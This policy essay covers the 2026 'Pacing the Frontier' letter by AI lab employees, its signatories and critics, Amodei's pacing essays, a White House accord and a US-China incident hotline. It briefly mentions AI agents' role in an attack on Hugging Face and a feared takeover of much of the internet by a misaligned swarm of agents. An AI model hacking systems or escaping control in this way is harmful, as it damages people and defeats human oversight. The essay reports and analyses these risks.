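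The signatories wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter named no tools for a later pause, but these might include ways to check how much computing power a rival is using, or a treaty that sets out who slows down and when.

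akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the first day, counts 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, with a few from elsewhere. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the blogger Willison. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

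A commentator, Andrew Trask, worked out what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces his figures:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

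These shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles don't give an exact staff count and Trask counted signatures by searching the web page. People who had not signed by the first evening may not have heard of the letter, or may work in sales rather than research. Thezvi notes that much more than 4% of the best-known people signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but not of what the typical employee thinks.

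Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories, 267 people, withheld their names. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If so many people chose anonymity even with their employers' approval, the fear of blame that Caviola and colleagues found in their experiments seems to exist in AI companies too. Listing an anonymous signatory's employer preserves some of the signature's value, because readers still learn that someone inside the company is worried.

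### Whether the wording was too weak

Thezvi thinks the letter got about as much support as wording that strong could have won. People who thought the evidence did not yet justify slowing down could still sign if they agreed that governments should prepare. Signatories' comments support this. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down if people are to survive. A third OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and hoped for a future with many superintelligences. A request for an immediate pause would probably not have won all three signatures.

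Nate Soares went through the letter clause by clause and concluded that it was "softpedaling". It opens by saying that AI could bring a much better future but that this is not guaranteed, which he considers a strange way to describe a serious chance of destroying civilisation. The signatories also want time to "address emerging risks". Soares suspects that readers will take this to mean models breaking out of tests, while many signatories mean AI replacing humanity. He doubts that the security measures and oversight mentioned in the letter would restrain a self-improving superintelligence. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

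Thezvi agrees with most of this and prefers Soares's version, but thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He also believes the ambiguity was deliberate and right.

That may be true of the signatures, but the letter still has to persuade officials who did not help draft it. A minister who thinks the emerging risks are leaky test environments can meet the request by ordering better test environments. The policy researcher Tim Fist noted that the letter neither proposes specific measures nor gives evidence that would convince lawmakers. Thezvi replies that including either would have been a serious mistake. If so, somebody had to supply both soon afterwards, before officials filled the gaps themselves.

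The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the same labs had championed openness days earlier, though Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign the open letter on the subject. Openness is in tension with the request for a way to slow AI, because governments can do little to slow the use of a model once anyone can download it. Wide release of the most capable models would therefore make any later slowdown harder to enforce.

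### Who signs when the request is demanding

The six statements do not show a simple trade between a demanding request and a long list of names.

| Statement | Request | Signatures | What AI companies would have to do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research letter, 2015 | Research on safe and beneficial AI | 11,251 | Nothing |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Support for 23 principles | 5,720 | Nothing specific |
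| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause above GPT-4 | Over 30,000 | Stop training larger models |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Attention to extinction risk | Over 350 at launch | Nothing |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Ban until two conditions are met | 134,015 | Stop developing superintelligence |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Tools for slowing down later | 1,324 by 2 August | Nothing |

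The signature totals are a poor measure of how popular each request would be among the same group of people. The two most demanding requests have the most signatures, but FLI invited the general public to sign them, while only company employees could sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

The trade-off between how much a statement demands and who supports it is clearer among those who would have to act on it. Company leaders signed the statements of 2015, May 2023 and July 2026, which required nothing from them straight away. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement drew support mainly from people outside the leading companies. Musk is a partial exception because he signed the pause letter, but he had no leading AI model to pause at the time.

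Scientists who want a law that companies oppose may get more help from 134,000 members of the public and some bishops than from the companies' chief scientists, but they need the chief scientists for a scheme that depends on companies opening their records. Insiders are also more credible when they warn about their own product, because they have reasons to keep quiet. But they are unlikely to sign the request that would hurt their employers most, so their signatures can show that the danger worries them without showing what they would accept to reduce it.

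### Amodei's essay and the September paper

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also persuaded him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

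He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

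Amodei's case for slowing down now resembles Bostrom's argument for a late pause. Amodei wrote that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on safety. He did not want to halt training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislatures worked on laws, which take time to pass.

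Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so readers had reason to ask whether the essay was partly an advertisement. That question matters less for the first step, because outsiders can check it.

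Both governments that would have to cooperate on the third step reacted badly. Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei had given it some grounds, since he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China during negotiations. He believes the restrictions give the United States a large enough lead to slow down, but Chinese officials could easily see the plan as a request that China stay behind.

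On 28 September, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and 18 other researchers published their paper on an intelligence explosion. It supplied much of the detail missing from *Pacing the Frontier*, which Pachocki and Clark had also signed. Its proposals on automation reports, inspectors and a way to suspend development would give officials specific measures to draft. The White House's next action came the following day, too soon for the paper to have had much influence on it.

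### The White House accord and the channel to China

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on what Trump now calls "super intelligence". The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign.

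Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single way of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could later become law.

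Huang could sign the accord because he already supported what it asks for: outside auditors and models kept under control. It includes no measures to slow development, which was the whole point of *Pacing the Frontier*. The companies made no promise to slow down, so for now the auditors have no such promise to check. An optimist could still call outside auditors a first step, because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it.

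In the same month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, along with plans for further talks. This is the closest any government has come to the international effort the employees requested. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it would not show how fast either country was training new models.

### After the November elections

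In November, soon after elections gave Democrats a new majority, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. He wanted the industry to take "meaningfully different actions". According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained on social media that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that a government should force it to. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately.

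Wang had not proposed a remedy, but politicians did. Sanders called on the new majority to pause advanced AI development, ban superintelligence and stop the building of data centres. Wang's post shows how a warning without a request can strengthen any campaign that has its demands ready. Sanders could use Wang's words to promote his own bill, which Wang may not have wanted.

That month, Amodei (2026) made his own requests more precise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

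The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes much of this but doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company determined to get round them. He also thinks the promise of embedded evaluators, the one step that companies took on their own, has been only partly fulfilled. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in, but with less access than employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

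Federal policy had moved the other way. The Washington State broadcaster TVW reported in November that Trump had signed orders limiting state regulation of AI and preferred a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine models before release.

### What the statements caused

Most of what happened in the autumn of 2026 came after both *Pacing the Frontier* and the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack only a week before the letter appeared. The attack may also have helped the letter succeed, since it alarmed many of the people who then signed. But the idea behind the letter was older than the attack, because Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, according to Axios.

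The accord's wording offers some evidence about its causes. Companies must ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, which closely matches the summer's incidents. The accord does not mention pacing, which suggests that the letter had less influence. The idea of using outside auditors could have come from Amodei's essay, the incidents or years of similar proposals. FLI was already calling for independent audits in 2023.

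The link between request and response is clearer in two cases. Altman promised embedded evaluators in direct reply to Amodei, and is unlikely to have chosen that measure at that time otherwise. In 2015, Musk gave $10 million for exactly the research the letter had proposed. Both men already sympathised and acted voluntarily, and neither needed a government to act. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act resembles the 2025 statement, but its sponsors introduced it after a summer of incidents, and a similar bill might have appeared without the statement.

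Governments can also act quickly without a joint statement. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Critics could fairly object that the administration had few published rules for this. But the restrictions were stricter than anything in the accord, and they took only weeks because officials used powers they already had.

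The series also suggests that the failure of the 2023 call for a pause did limited damage to credibility. No pause happened and no catastrophe followed, yet more than a thousand insiders issued a new warning three years later, and their companies endorsed it. But the organisers of the 2026 letter avoided the word "pause", and thezvi lists the use of "pacing" instead of earlier terms such as "pause" and "shutdown" among the letter's key moves. Asking for an immediate halt may have become somewhat less credible, even though the people giving the warning kept their credibility.

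By December 2026, the tools the employees wanted still did not exist. The first full safety report took fourteen months. If governments began work on the tools now and took just as long, they would finish in February 2028, seven months before the September paper's rough date for automated research. The tools would probably take longer, because verifying that American and Chinese companies have both slowed down is much harder than writing a report.
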